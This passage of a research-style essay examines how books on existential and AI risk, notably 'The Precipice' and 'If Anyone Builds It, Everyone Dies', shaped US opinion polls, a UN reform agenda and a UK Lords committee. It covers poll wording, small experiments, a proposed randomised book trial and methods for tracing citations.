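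*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out between the last two polls in the table, which differ by two points. The margin of error on that difference is about 5.5 points, so there is no sign of an effect. However, two polls with samples this small can reliably detect only a change of about 8 points (21 million adults) or more, so they would have missed almost any realistic effect.

National averages can hide changes within groups. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned in 2023. By 2026 the figures were 61 and 44 percent. A 19-point rise among tens of millions of liberals more likely reflects the subject becoming partisan than the effect of a book, though a book read almost entirely by liberals could produce the same pattern.

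Events in September 2026 were a much bigger shock than any book launch. On the 8th, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic resigned and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, as SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) recounts. Within days, a safety researcher at one of the leading companies publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above one in ten. *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat* (Brumfiel, 2026) described fears of AI wiping out humanity as surging that week. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll taken from 18 to 21 September. *The AI Doc* reached Netflix the same month, so someone comparing polls from August and October could credit the film with a rise in concern that the warnings had caused.

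Interviewing the same people twice makes small changes easier to see. In 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center re-interviewed 93 percent of its first sample about four months later. Comparing the two full samples showed a fall of 2.4 points in the share expecting AI to be bad for the country, with a margin of 4.8 points either way. Comparing each person with their own earlier answer showed a fall of 1.4 points, with a margin of 3.7. Opposition to new data centres nearby rose by about 12 points over the same period, so opinions about AI can shift quickly when the subject is local and concrete. But a panel has the same weakness as any repeated poll, because everyone in it lives through the same news.

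### How the wording moves the answer

"Concerned about the possibility" is ambiguous. People may say yes because they think extinction is likely, or because even a remote chance of it would be terrible. Asking about likelihood removes this ambiguity, but the results still vary widely. In an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News, 53 percent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. The following summer, only 27 percent of 3,008 registered voters called extinction from AI likely (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Voters aren't quite the same population as adults, but the fear is unlikely to have halved in seven months.

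Some of these answers are not well thought out. In the Yahoo survey, 63 percent thought AI would probably become too advanced for humans to control. Android Central reported that 61 percent in the same survey thought AI would probably never surpass human intelligence, so at least 24 percent must have agreed with both. The two statements can both be true, but someone who had absorbed the argument of *Superintelligence* would be unlikely to accept the second.

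Asking people to endorse a statement produces higher numbers. In July 2023, YouGov asked 1,001 voters about the extinction statement published that May, on behalf of the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group. Seventy percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement is easy to agree with because it doesn't say what anyone would have to give up. Only about 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same sentence in 2024, so the results depend on who is asked as well as on the wording.

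Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the highest figure for concern. At the end of September, 73 percent of respondents were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The September warnings may have raised that figure, but the wording may have too, because a threat that "could potentially" arise is easier to accept than the end of the human race. Almost everyone gave Quinnipiac an opinion, while 18 percent told YouGov in the spring that they were not sure. Excluding those people would raise YouGov's figure from 45 to 55 percent.

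YouGov's question may not measure views about AI very precisely. In February and March 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 people almost the same question about "a technology", without mentioning AI, and 41 percent were concerned. Much of the concern about AI could therefore be a general unease that predates these books.

Researchers can learn more by asking about a belief that is distinctive to one book. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the existential risk from pandemics far above that from nuclear war or climate change. When YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 Americans to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, 55 percent chose nuclear war, 34 percent climate change and 26 percent a pandemic. Pandemics came last of the three, five years after the book was published and the COVID-19 pandemic began. Ord's estimates covered permanent collapse as well as extinction, but the public clearly hadn't adopted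 the book's ranking.

People who call extinction likely may still not treat it as a political issue. In Jain's poll, 6 percent of voters put AI among their two most important issues, and 25 percent thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that highly. A book could therefore persuade people of the danger without giving politicians any reason to expect votes for acting on it.

### Comparing audiences with everyone else

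In the late 2024 poll that MarketingProfs reported, 49 percent of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36 percent overall. The difference may exist because learning about AI worries people or because worried people read more about it. The same ambiguity affects any comparison between people who have read a book and people who haven't.

At an event for his book with Yudkowsky, Soares spoke at Harvard on 11 March 2026, then took questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, a physicist there. About 180 people attended. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) matches the answers of 89 attendees who completed a survey both before and after the event.

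Before Soares spoke, 93 percent of the audience agreed with the extinction statement. After the event, 96 percent did, so the event can account for at most 3 points. Comparing the 96 percent with the 70 percent of voters who agreed in 2023 would give an effect of 26 points, but almost all of that gap came from who had decided to attend and from the years between the two surveys.

Respondents also estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They were told to assume that companies could proceed largely unimpeded, an assumption that probably made their estimates higher. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

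| Earlier familiarity with the subject | People | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | −4 points |

This is better evidence than a comparison with outsiders, but it has no control group. People who have just heard an hour of discussion about extinction and then see the same questions again can guess how the speaker hopes their answers will change. Anonymity reduces the pressure to give those answers but doesn't remove it. Half the attendees are missing from the matched sample, and the survey ended with the event, so nobody knows what the 89 thought a month later. One of the two investigators was also the speaker and the book's co-author.

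Across the rows, newcomers' answers shifted most. Only two of the ten experts changed their answers, and both lowered them. If a book's buyers already know the argument, as many who pre-ordered *What We Owe the Future* did, the book may change fewer minds per copy than it would among readers new to it.

### Experiments with short messages

The largest randomised test examined an objection to the books, not the books themselves. Critics say that discussing extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They randomly assigned participants to read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits.

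Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks without making them less concerned about immediate harms, which still worried them more in every case. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection. It doesn't settle whether catastrophic risks crowd out other issues in government, where limited time for legislation makes it harder to attend to both. The experiments also measured only immediate reactions, because people saw the headlines and answered the questions in the same survey.

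Changing opinions and getting people to act may require different messages. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages would make them most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person completed fifteen rounds, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk came last.

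Trippenbach and colleagues argue that reminders of death make people defensive, so a title as stark as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* may put most people off. But their test did not measure defensiveness or whether anyone's beliefs changed. It used forced choices, which only rank messages against each other, so even the lowest-ranked message could persuade people. Each theme also had only three messages, so one unpopular message could pull down its average. Mental health scored poorly largely because of one message about an AI therapist, and without it the theme's average was neutral.

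The results are consistent if extinction messages raise concern but give people little idea of what to do about it. None of these studies followed people long enough to test this explanation, and none recorded whether they later signed or wrote anything. Unlike most people in the message test, the Harvard newcomers had also chosen to spend an evening on the subject.

### How people receive longtermism

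Rethink Priorities has tested the books' vocabulary in three pilot studies. In one, it randomly divided about 2,100 American adults into three groups. One group rated a set of terms, another rated their descriptions, and the third rated both. Longtermism received the worst ratings in all three groups. The second group saw only its description, which mentioned a future "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away", so the idea was unpopular as well as the word.

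In another study, about 1,200 British adults rated several ideas from 1 to 7, each presented with a description. AI safety averaged 6.00, reducing global catastrophic risks 5.95, giving effectively to charity 5.65 and longtermism 4.75. From these ratings, Rethink Priorities estimated that about 78 percent of people would rate AI safety higher than longtermism. Longtermism was also the subject people least wanted to learn more about. Its average rating was still above the midpoint of 4, so people did not, on average, dislike it.

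Mentioning catastrophe doesn't seem to put people off. In the remaining study, with about 1,400 Americans, some people read that preparing for pandemics meant strengthening health systems, while others read about diseases that "could threaten the destruction of humanity". The two groups liked what they read about equally. An official could therefore draw on the pandemic chapters of *The Precipice* with little political risk, and might well leave out the philosophy.

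Ratings of one-sentence descriptions are weak evidence of how reading *What We Owe the Future* affects people, because MacAskill spends the whole book answering doubts that a single sentence raises. Each person in the British study also rated every item, which encourages people to compare the items, and Rethink Priorities warned against relying heavily on the results until it had replicated them.

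### A randomised trial of a book

A book could change opinion more than the headlines in an experiment, because it takes hours to read and makes a much longer argument. But people choose the books they read and may already agree with them, which could make the effect smaller. In research on American cable news, the political scientists Kevin Arceneaux and Martin Johnson found that partisan programmes tended to have more effect on people who would rather have watched entertainment than on those who wanted to watch the news.

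A trial could deal with both differences by giving away books at random to people who had asked for them:

1. Offer a free book to several thousand adults and ask each to rank a list of titles on different subjects, including *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
2. Before sending anything, ask everyone about AI, among enough questions on other subjects to hide the purpose.
3. Take the people who ranked the book first and draw lots. Half receive it and half receive their second choice.
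4. Draw lots in the same way among people who ranked it lower, to find out whether the book affects people who would not have chosen it.
5. Repeat the questions after one month, six months and a year. Include an open question about likely causes of extinction and a chance to do something, such as write to a representative.
6. Compare people according to the book they received, whether or not they read it.

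News such as the September 2026 warnings would reach both groups, so a difference between them would still be due to the book. Step 6 matters because leaving out people who never opened their copy would bring back the problem of self-selection. To estimate the effect of reading, the researcher divides the difference between the groups by the difference in how many read the book:

effect of reading = difference in opinion ÷ difference in share who read it.

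Suppose 42 percent of the first group read the book, 2 percent of the second group read it anyway, and the groups' average estimates of the extinction risk differ by 4 points. The effect of reading is then 4 ÷ 0.40 = 10 points, about the same as among the moderately informed people at Harvard. This assumes that receiving the book without reading it has no effect, which is less certain than usual when the title states the book's conclusion.

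The number of people needed in each group is about

n = 2 × (2.8 × s ÷ d)² × (1 − r²),

where s is the spread (standard deviation) of people's estimates, d is the difference to detect and r is the correlation between a person's answers before and after. Annenberg found a correlation of 0.64 for people's expectations of AI's effect on the country. If s is 28 points and the difference is 4 points, the trial needs about 450 people per group. If half the effect has faded after six months, it needs about 1,800. Allowing for a fifth of them to drop out brings the total to roughly 4,500.

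The trial would cost about $160,000 before salaries, at $20 per book including postage and $15 per person for the surveys. 80,000 Hours spent about the same on its *AI 2027* video. The trial's budget covers only people who ranked the book first. Studying people who ranked it lower would require a second sample of similar size, and giving away copies would still not show exactly how the book affects people willing to pay for one.

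Researchers could also run the lottery among legislative aides. They would have to assign whole offices, since colleagues lend each other books, and there might be too few offices to detect a small effect. The trial would also miss people who changed their minds after hearing an interview or reading a review. To include them, researchers could take many towns, stock the book in libraries and advertise it in a random half, then poll residents of every town.

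## Tracing The Precipice in the UN report Our Common Agenda

Nobody has run such a lottery among the officials who draft United Nations reports, so researchers have to infer from documents whether a book influenced them, usually by citation tracing. A researcher finds where an official text credits the book, checks whether the language matches, and works out how the book could have reached the drafters. The researcher then looks for other sources of the same ideas and checks what became of each proposal.

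Ord's *The Precipice* is a good worked example because the UN listed the book as a source and later carried out some of the proposals. In September 2021, eighteen months after the book appeared, Secretary-General António Guterres presented the United Nations' *Our Common Agenda* (2021), a plan for reforming international cooperation. He proposed several new institutions to look after future generations and prepare for "extreme, catastrophic and existential risks".

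### Finding the citation

The official text of the report, which has 131 numbered paragraphs, mentions neither Ord nor *The Precipice*. A separate fourteen-page document, the United Nations' *Acknowledgments and selected references*, credits the book as "Ord, T. (2020) The Precipice". Searching that document for "Toby Ord" would miss the entry because the list uses initials, and searching for "ord" would also return every "order" and "record". The best search term is the most unusual word in the title, "precipice".

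Searches also produce false hits. A search for "what we owe" in the same document finds *What We Owe Each Other*, a book about the social contract by the economist Minouche Shafik. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* was published a year later.

The list has two parts. Part A has 38 written contributions to the UN's consultation. Part B has 172 "other selected references", including *The Precipice*, the UN Charter, the World Happiness Report and a web story called "Fishing for plastic". Ord's book is therefore one of 210 entries, or about half a percent. Saying that "the UN cited *The Precipice*" without giving this total makes the citation seem more significant than it is.

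But the book's share of the entries may understate its importance, since most of them are about unrelated subjects such as tax, schooling and domestic violence. Only eight titles mention future generations or duties between generations, and *The Precipice* seems to be the only entry devoted to human extinction. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* isn't on the list. If the drafters took the idea of existential risk from a source they cited, it was most likely Ord's book.

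The UN warned that its list of references is not exhaustive and that inclusion "does not constitute endorsement". It also described the references as sources that the report had drawn on, which implies slightly more than a courtesy mention. However, the entry for Ord's book has no page number and no link to any paragraph, so it doesn't show what the drafters used.

The illustrated edition of *Our Common Agenda* (2021) is slightly more useful for tracing sources, because its designers added links to them. The passage on future generations links to two older documents, discussed below. The page with the main passage on existential risk links to only one source, the statute of the International Law Commission.

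### Reading the language

The word "existential" appears five times in the report, in four of its 131 paragraphs. A researcher should check whether each use refers to existential risk as Bostrom and Ord define it.

| Paragraph | Use of the word | Does it fit the definition? |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | Large-scale disinformation is "an existential risk to humanity" | No |
| 60 | COVID-19 exposed gaps to fix before "more extreme, or even existential, threats" | Probably |
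| 97 | Some risks are "even existential", since nuclear weapons gave humanity the power to cause its own extinction | Yes |
| 97 | Technology, climate change and animal-borne diseases make "global catastrophic or even existential risks" possible | Yes |
| 98 | The world should "better define and identify" such risks | Yes, though Guterres offered no definition |

The disinformation passage makes a simple word count unreliable. Disinformation can wreck elections and vaccination campaigns, but people can recover from both. The most charitable reading is that a public unable to agree on facts would cope worse with every other danger. Ord's separate term for this is "existential risk factor", something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one. His main example is great-power war.

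Searching for the exact phrase "existential risk" gives three hits, but one is the passage on disinformation, which shouldn't be counted. It also misses the nuclear sentence and the warning after COVID-19. Even a search for "existential" would miss paragraph 40, where Guterres wrote that a promise to protect future generations must now cover threats to "the very viability of human life on earth".

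The nuclear sentence is weak evidence of Ord's influence. It resembles the book's claim that a period of heightened danger began in 1945, but people had been saying similar things for decades. In 1955, Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists publicly asked whether humanity would put an end to itself. The phrase "extreme, global catastrophic or even existential risks" is better evidence. It separates disasters that kill a large part of humanity from ones that destroy its future, a distinction that researchers in Bostrom and Ord's field make routinely but diplomats seldom made before 2020.

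Omissions, as well as borrowed language, are relevant to tracing the book's influence on the report. Ord ranked AI as by far the greatest risk. Guterres's list of possible extreme events includes another pandemic, a new war, a biological attack, a cyberattack, a nuclear event and an environmental disaster. It doesn't name AI, although AI could fall under "technological or scientific developments gone awry". The report also includes none of Ord's probabilities.

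The report mentions AI elsewhere, in a proposal that regulation should keep it "aligned with shared global values". AI safety researchers use "aligned" for systems whose goals match what people want, but the word is also standard in UN documents, so the overlap is probably a coincidence.

"Long-termism" is also a weak match. It appears in a sentence about improving governments' ability to plan ahead, where it means the opposite of short-termism, not the moral view MacAskill defends. The proposed envoy for future generations would represent people born over the coming century, a far shorter horizon than Ord's. Guterres put their number at 10.9 billion, which seems to be a mistake, since a chart in the illustrated edition gives that figure as the world's total population in 2100.

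The drafters seem to have adopted Ord's category of risk without the ranking of dangers inside it or much of the philosophy behind it.

### How Ord reached the drafters

Ord was also one of the report's advisers. UN member states had asked for the report in September 2020, in a declaration marking the UN's 75th anniversary. Guterres's executive office ran the consultation for the report, according to IISD, a think tank that follows UN negotiations. The UN Foundation, a charity that supports the UN's work, and Brazil's Igarapé Institute helped. Guterres invited a group of "thought leaders" to speak or to send papers and videos, and some met diplomats. An online exercise collected more than 520 proposals from 147 countries.

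The UN asked Ord to contribute as an outside expert. He stressed that "future generations" does not just mean young people, and that international institutions should start to deal with risks worse than COVID-19, including existential ones.

Both points appear in the report, where Guterres wrote that today's young people are "distinct from future generations" and that COVID-19 "may pale in comparison to future challenges". These passages match Ord's advice more closely than anything in the report matches material found only in The Precipice. The match doesn't prove that Ord's advice shaped the report, because many people were warning in 2021 that the next disaster could be worse, and Guterres had to distinguish young people from future generations because the report has a separate section on each.

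After the report came out, Ord wrote on Twitter that he had never imagined so many proposals of this kind in a single UN report. He sounds like someone who had given advice but had not drafted the proposals, though a public message of congratulation is weak evidence of who wrote them.

An official working on *Our Common Agenda* could also have picked up Ord's argument without reading *The Precipice*, from his short essay "Existential risks to humanity". The UN Development Programme (UNDP) published the essay in December 2020 in its *Human Development Report 2020*, which is about the pressure people put on the planet. The United Nations lists that report among its references for *Our Common Agenda*, so two of the 172 entries in part B contain Ord's writing.

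The essay is good evidence that Ord had access, but he wrote it himself, so a coder should not count its wording as language that UN officials borrowed.

Ord therefore reached the drafters through both *The Precipice* and his work as an adviser, but a researcher who relied on the reference list would credit only the book. Part A names 38 written contributions, none of them Ord's. The UN acknowledged that people had also contributed through discussions, brainstorming sessions and presentations, which a bibliography doesn't record.

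The book could still deserve some credit for the advice. Guterres's office may have invited Ord because someone there had read it or heard of it. But Ord had already advised the World Bank and the World Health Organization, which is a UN agency, so the UN had other ways to find Ord. The invitation and the emails that led to it would be better evidence of the book's role than any comparison of texts.

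### Other sources for the same ideas

Many of the proposals for future generations have sources much older than *The Precipice*, and Guterres named several of them in the report.

- **The Brundtland report (1987).** A UN commission chaired by Gro Harlem Brundtland, a Norwegian prime minister, popularised the idea of sustainable development. Guterres quoted its complaint that living people were "rapidly closing the options for future generations".
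- **The UNESCO declaration (1997).** The UN's education and science agency set out duties that present generations owe to future ones. Guterres suggested building the new Declaration on Future Generations on it.
- **Ban Ki-moon's proposal (2013).** Guterres credited this earlier Secretary-General with the idea behind the special envoy.
- **The Mary Robinson Foundation's paper (2016).** A foundation set up by the former Irish president argued for guardians to speak for future generations. The report includes a "Commission of Global Guardians for the Future" among the options for the UN.
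- **The UN Foundation's paper (2021).** Its title calls for a global agenda to "Understand, Act for, and Represent Future Generations". The report's proposals are similarly divided between long-term thinking and representation.

The UN Foundation is a particularly strong alternative to Ord as an influence on the report because it submitted a paper and helped run the consultation. It also belonged to an insider network that had formed around sustainable development rather than existential risk. The envoy and the declaration could easily have appeared in the report without Ord's writing.

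Even the concern about extinction was not new to the UN. The UNESCO declaration warned in 1997 that "the very existence of humankind and its environment are threatened".

COVID-19 could also explain much of the rest. Governments promised in their anniversary declaration to "be prepared", and Guterres presented the proposals on major risks as lessons from the pandemic. It's hard to separate the book's effect from the pandemic's, as it is with the search data for spring 2020.

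The pandemic would lead most governments to prepare for another pandemic, and perhaps for other sudden shocks. But it killed well under 1 percent of humanity, so it is less obvious why it would lead them to consider risks that could kill everyone. Ord's influence is most plausible in the two or three paragraphs of the report that make this step.

Comparing the UN's proposals with the book's recommendations supports this. Ord suggested exploring both new international institutions to reduce existential risk and ways to represent future generations in democratic bodies. These suggestions are so general that almost any of Guterres's proposals would fit them. Ord's more unusual suggestion, that countries consider making it an international crime to recklessly risk human extinction, is missing from *Our Common Agenda*. Its inclusion would have made the case for the book's influence much stronger.

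### What became of the proposals

A proposal in a Secretary-General's report is not binding. Member states decide whether to adopt it, and the UN can carry out only what it has the authority and money to do.

| Proposal in 2021 | Position in late 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Summit of the Future in September 2023 | Took place on 22–23 September 2024 | Adopted, a year late |
| Declaration on Future Generations | States adopted it in September 2024 and will review it in 2028 | Adopted, not legally binding |
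| Special Envoy for Future Generations | No money and no appointment | Stalled |
| Emergency Platform for global crises | States promised a stronger response to "complex global shocks" | Weakened |
| Futures Lab | A network builds forecasting and planning skills across the UN | Adopted |
| Global Risk Report every five years | First edition in July 2025, second promised for December 2026 | Adopted |
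| Trusteeship Council to act for future generations | Absent from the titles of the summit's 56 agreed actions | Apparently dropped |

The summit produced the Pact for the Future, with the declaration and a compact on digital technology as annexes. The United Nations' *About the Pact* traces the Pact to the 2020 anniversary declaration and states that *Our Common Agenda* "informed" it. Global Issues' *Pact for the Future* (2024) reported that leaders adopted all three texts by consensus on 22 September 2024, despite a last-minute amendment from Russia, Iran, North Korea, Syria and others.

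In the second paragraph of the final Pact, printed in the United Nations' *Pact for the Future, Global Digital Compact and Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), world leaders declared themselves "confronted by rising catastrophic and existential risks". What appears to be an earlier draft, the United Nations' *Pact for the Future*, has "potentially catastrophic and existential risks". Negotiators kept the wording on existential risk and strengthened it by replacing "potentially" with "rising".

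However, the sentence is in the introduction, where strong language commits governments to little. None of the titles of the 56 actions contains "existential" or "catastrophic". The sentence's meaning is also uncertain, because the same paragraph warns of "persistent crisis and breakdown", from which humanity could presumably recover. A coder applying the test used for *Our Common Agenda* should mark the sentence as unclear.

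The United Nations' Declaration on Future Generations was harder to negotiate. Diplomats contested every sentence for months, according to the Stimson Center's *Who Could Be the Special Envoy for Future Generations?* (2024). Peace Child International, a youth charity, complained in its *Commentary on the Zero Draft* that most of the commitments in that early version had little to do with existential threats. They covered peace, poverty, racism, migration, education and health, which the charity called desirable "like motherhood and apple pie". In the preamble of the adopted *Declaration on Future Generations*, states recognised "complex and interrelated opportunities, challenges and risks", a very broad phrase that does not specify existential risks.

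The UN came close to appointing a special envoy for future generations. In the declaration, governments agreed only to "take note of" Guterres's proposal, a phrase that the General Assembly has confirmed expresses neither approval nor disapproval in UN documents. Even so, the World Federalist Movement's *One big step closer to a UN Special Envoy on Future Generations* reported that Guy Ryder, the UN's head of policy, announced at a conference in Hamburg on 7 October 2024 that an appointment was coming.

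The appointment has not been made. Tilbury (2026), in *Future Generations in Global Governance*, explains that the member states' budget committee declined to fund the post in June 2025. Officials had nonetheless finished a job description and a budget by July. The United Nations' *Paragraph 32(a)*, a page that tracks this commitment, now lists the appointment as "temporarily on hold" because of the organisation's finances and reforms. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, according to Massoud (2026), in *US envoy says next UN Secretary General should be chosen on merit*, so his successor will probably make the decision.

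A researcher who stopped tracing in October 2024 would have recorded the envoy as a success. Researchers should therefore date each outcome they record and return to unfinished ones. The next natural time to check is 2028, when the General Assembly will hold a high-level meeting to review the declaration.

The Emergency Platform lost its most ambitious feature, an automatic trigger. Guterres had wanted any large enough crisis, whatever its cause, to activate the platform and bring together governments, UN agencies, banks and companies. The title of the corresponding action in the Pact mentions only strengthening the response to shocks. Guterres later promised to finish standard procedures for such events by December 2025, according to IISD's *Inaugural Report Identifies AI, Frontier Tech as Top Risks in 2025-2031*. Written procedures could be useful in a crisis, but they fall well short of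 an automatic trigger.

The Futures Lab and the Global Risk Report did better, probably because the UN's own staff could do much of the work and neither required governments to give up any power. The Futures Lab became a network that trains UN staff to think about the long term. Tilbury describes a planned network of contact officials for future generations in UN bodies, and thinks this less visible work may prove as important as the envoy.

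The risk report has the clearest documented origin of all these measures. A note in the United Nations' *UN Global Risk Report* (2025) credits the concept to page 65 of *Our Common Agenda* (2021), which proposes a risk report right after the passage on existential risks. *Our Common Agenda* includes Ord's book in its reference list, but nothing connects the book to that particular page. The World Economic Forum's global risks report, published annually since 2006, is at least as likely a model.

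The UN's global risk report has moved some way from *The Precipice*. The International Environment Forum's *UN Global Risk Report 2024* (2025) explains that the UN surveyed more than 1,100 people in 134 countries about a wide range of risks, including pandemics and AI but also pollution, mass migration and, once again, disinformation. The survey measured what officials and experts worry about, whereas Ord estimated the chance that humanity loses its future. AI ranked among the top risks, as it did for Ord, but by 2024 ChatGPT and warnings from leading scientists had given people many other reasons to worry about it.

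The same drift is visible in Europe. On 4 March 2026 the European Commission adopted a Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness, presenting it as its contribution to the Pact. Tilbury contrasts the Commission's speed with the UN's delays. In her account, the strategy deals with education, jobs, housing, health care and inheritance taxes, and existential risk doesn't come up. Counting it as uptake of Ord's book because it descends from the Pact would mean counting social and economic policy as action on existential risk.

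### Grading the uptake

The table sorts policy uptake into four grades. Its last column covers only the evidence for *The Precipice* itself, because a work's ideas can reach a much higher grade than the work deserves.

| Grade | What it requires | Evidence for *The Precipice* |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mention | An official text or speaker names the work or its author | Certain: the UN's reference list |
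| 2. Borrowed language | Officials use wording that probably came from the work or its author | Probable: the passage on catastrophic and existential risks, perhaps through Ord's advice |
| 3. Proposal | Officials recommend a measure that the work also recommends, and something connects the two | Weak: the fit is general, and several proposals have older sources |
| 4. Adopted measure | A government or institution carries the measure out | Weak: the UN published a risk report, but nothing ties it to the book |

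The first grade is the easiest to reach and means the least. One entry in a 210-item bibliography counts the same as a speech to the General Assembly that same month in which Boris Johnson, the British prime minister, quoted Ord by name. Researchers should record where a mention appears and who made it, since far more people hear a prime minister's speech than read a separate list of references.

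The second grade depends on whether Ord's advice, the UNDP essay and the book count as one body of ideas. If they do, those ideas very probably shaped a few paragraphs of *Our Common Agenda*, and a version of the wording appeared in an agreement that 193 countries negotiated. The evidence that the book alone had an influence is thinner, because Ord could have given the same advice in 2021 without having published it.

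For the third and fourth grades, each measure has to be judged separately. The envoy shouldn't count towards *The Precipice* even if the next Secretary-General appoints one, because Guterres traced the idea to 2013. The declaration has a similar problem, with an earlier source at UNESCO. The Global Risk Report is the best remaining candidate, since Guterres named no earlier source for it and proposed it as a response to the kinds of risk Ord writes about. A draft of that page from before Ord gave his advice, or the page author's recollections, could raise the grade or rule out the book's influence.

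## Tracing The Precipice in UK parliamentary and government work

The UN cited *The Precipice* only in a list of references, without indicating which passages its officials had used. The book's influence is easier to trace in the UK Parliament, where committees publish transcripts of their hearings, number every written submission and cite both in the footnotes of their reports. A researcher can often follow a proposal from the witness who made it to the resulting recommendation, or find the stage at which it disappeared.

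If *The Precipice* influenced any group of British legislators, one would expect to see it in the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning. The Lords appointed the committee on 15 October 2020, seven months after Ord's book came out, and Ord sent it written evidence that cited the book. Its twelve members published *Preparing for Extreme Risks* on 3 December 2021.

### Where a book can appear

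| Place | Who decides to include the book | What a mention shows |
|---|---|---|
| Written evidence | The person submitting it, sometimes the book's author | Someone wanted the committee to know about the book |
| Oral evidence | A witness the committee invited | An invited expert thinks the book is relevant |
| Footnote in a committee report | The members and their staff | They used the book to support a point |
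| Speech | One politician, or a speechwriter | Someone in that office knows the book |
| Government response | Ministers and officials | The government took a position on the book's ideas |
| Strategy or law | Ministers and officials, or Parliament | The book may have influenced what the state does |

A mention in one of the lower rows usually carries more weight, but an absence there means less, because government strategies rarely credit the books that influenced them. Committee reports routinely cite their sources. The first three chapters of *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, for example, have 203 footnotes to 107 paragraphs, so a source's absence from that report is more informative.

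Written evidence is the easiest type of source to misread. Parliament publishes it on its website under its own reference numbers, so a careless searcher could report an author's submission as a parliamentary citation of the book.

### How to search

Hansard is the official edited record of what members say in debates in both Houses. Select committee evidence and reports are on a separate part of Parliament's website, and most government strategies and ministers' speeches are on the government's. A full search has to cover all three:

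1. List the documents before searching: the evidence, the transcripts, the report, the government's response, any later strategy and the debate on the report. Check whether any of them changed its name. The promised "national resilience strategy" came out in December 2022 as the UK Government Resilience Framework.
2. Search for "Toby Ord", "Dr Ord", "Ord, T" and "Precipice", matching whole words only.
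3. Search for the number of the author's submission, which for Ord is RSK0033. Committees cite written evidence by number, so this finds uses that never name the book.
4. Search for the ideas, using "existential risk", "existential threat", "existential catastrophe", "extinction", "one in six" and "1 in 6". In Hansard, start several years before the book came out to get a baseline.
5. Search for "extreme risk" and read each passage to see what the speaker meant.
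6. Sort the hits by speaker. Keep the author's own words, and the names of organisations, apart from everything else.
7. Write down the zeros, with the exact terms, chapters and dates they cover.

The fifth step is necessary because Ord and his colleagues used different terms when writing for officials. *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021), a report for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, calls threats to humanity "extreme risks", a term that covers both existential risks and disasters that kill a tenth or more of the population.

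But "extreme risk" also covers much that has nothing to do with Ord. The Lords committee defined it as a high-impact event that would cause widespread damage to society and hinder the government's objectives, even if it affected only one region, so a burst dam could qualify. The definition includes nothing about extinction or losses humanity could never recover from.

Searching for "Ord" works even less well in Westminster documents than in UN ones, because it also matches every "Lord" and the surname of Penny Mordaunt, the minister then responsible for the national risk register. Searching for "Toby" finds Toby Harris, a peer who gave evidence to the committee. "MacAskill" appears four times in the first three chapters, each time referring to Kristen MacAskill, a Cambridge engineer who also submitted evidence.

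Footnotes need checking too. One in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* credits a point about international work on AI to Piers Millett, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, but the question number it cites is from a hearing on 13 January 2021 at which Millett did not appear. The four people who made the point, including a researcher from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, were all at that hearing. Anyone counting citations by institution from the footnotes would credit Oxford instead of Cambridge.

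### What the search finds

The committee received 99 written submissions and heard 85 witnesses in 29 sessions. The table gives counts for the report's first three chapters, which deal with central government, and for two transcripts. These are the House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2021), from the January hearing on technology, and the House of Lords debate of 12 January 2023 on the report.

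| Search | Report, chapters 1–3 | Hearing on technology | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *The Precipice* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RSK0033 (Ord's evidence) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "One in six" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Existential risk" or "risks", as an idea | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| The same words in the Cambridge centre's name | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| *On the Future*, by Martin Rees | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *What We Owe the Future*, by MacAskill | Not yet published | Not yet published | 1 |

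The phrase "existential risk" appears eleven times across the three documents, but eight of those are in the name of a research centre. The other three are two uses by witnesses at the hearing and one by a committee member during the debate.

Peers named five books and a film in the debate, so a dislike of popular media doesn't explain the zeros for Ord. Besides the two books in the table, they mentioned *Apocalypse How?* by the former minister Oliver Letwin, Robert Harris's novel *The Second Sleep*, Laura Spinney's history of the 1918 flu, and the pandemic thriller *Contagion*. Letwin and Robert Harris had both been witnesses, and Rees was on the committee, so three of the five books were by people the members had worked with or questioned.

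The committee did draw on Ord's field. Thirteen of the 203 footnotes in the first three chapters cite the Cambridge centre or researchers from there or the Future of Humanity Institute, but none of the thirteen cites Ord. Committees leave many submissions uncited, and somebody may well have read Ord's carefully. Still, the text shows clear influence from colleagues who appeared in person but not from the book.

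### Comparing the proposals

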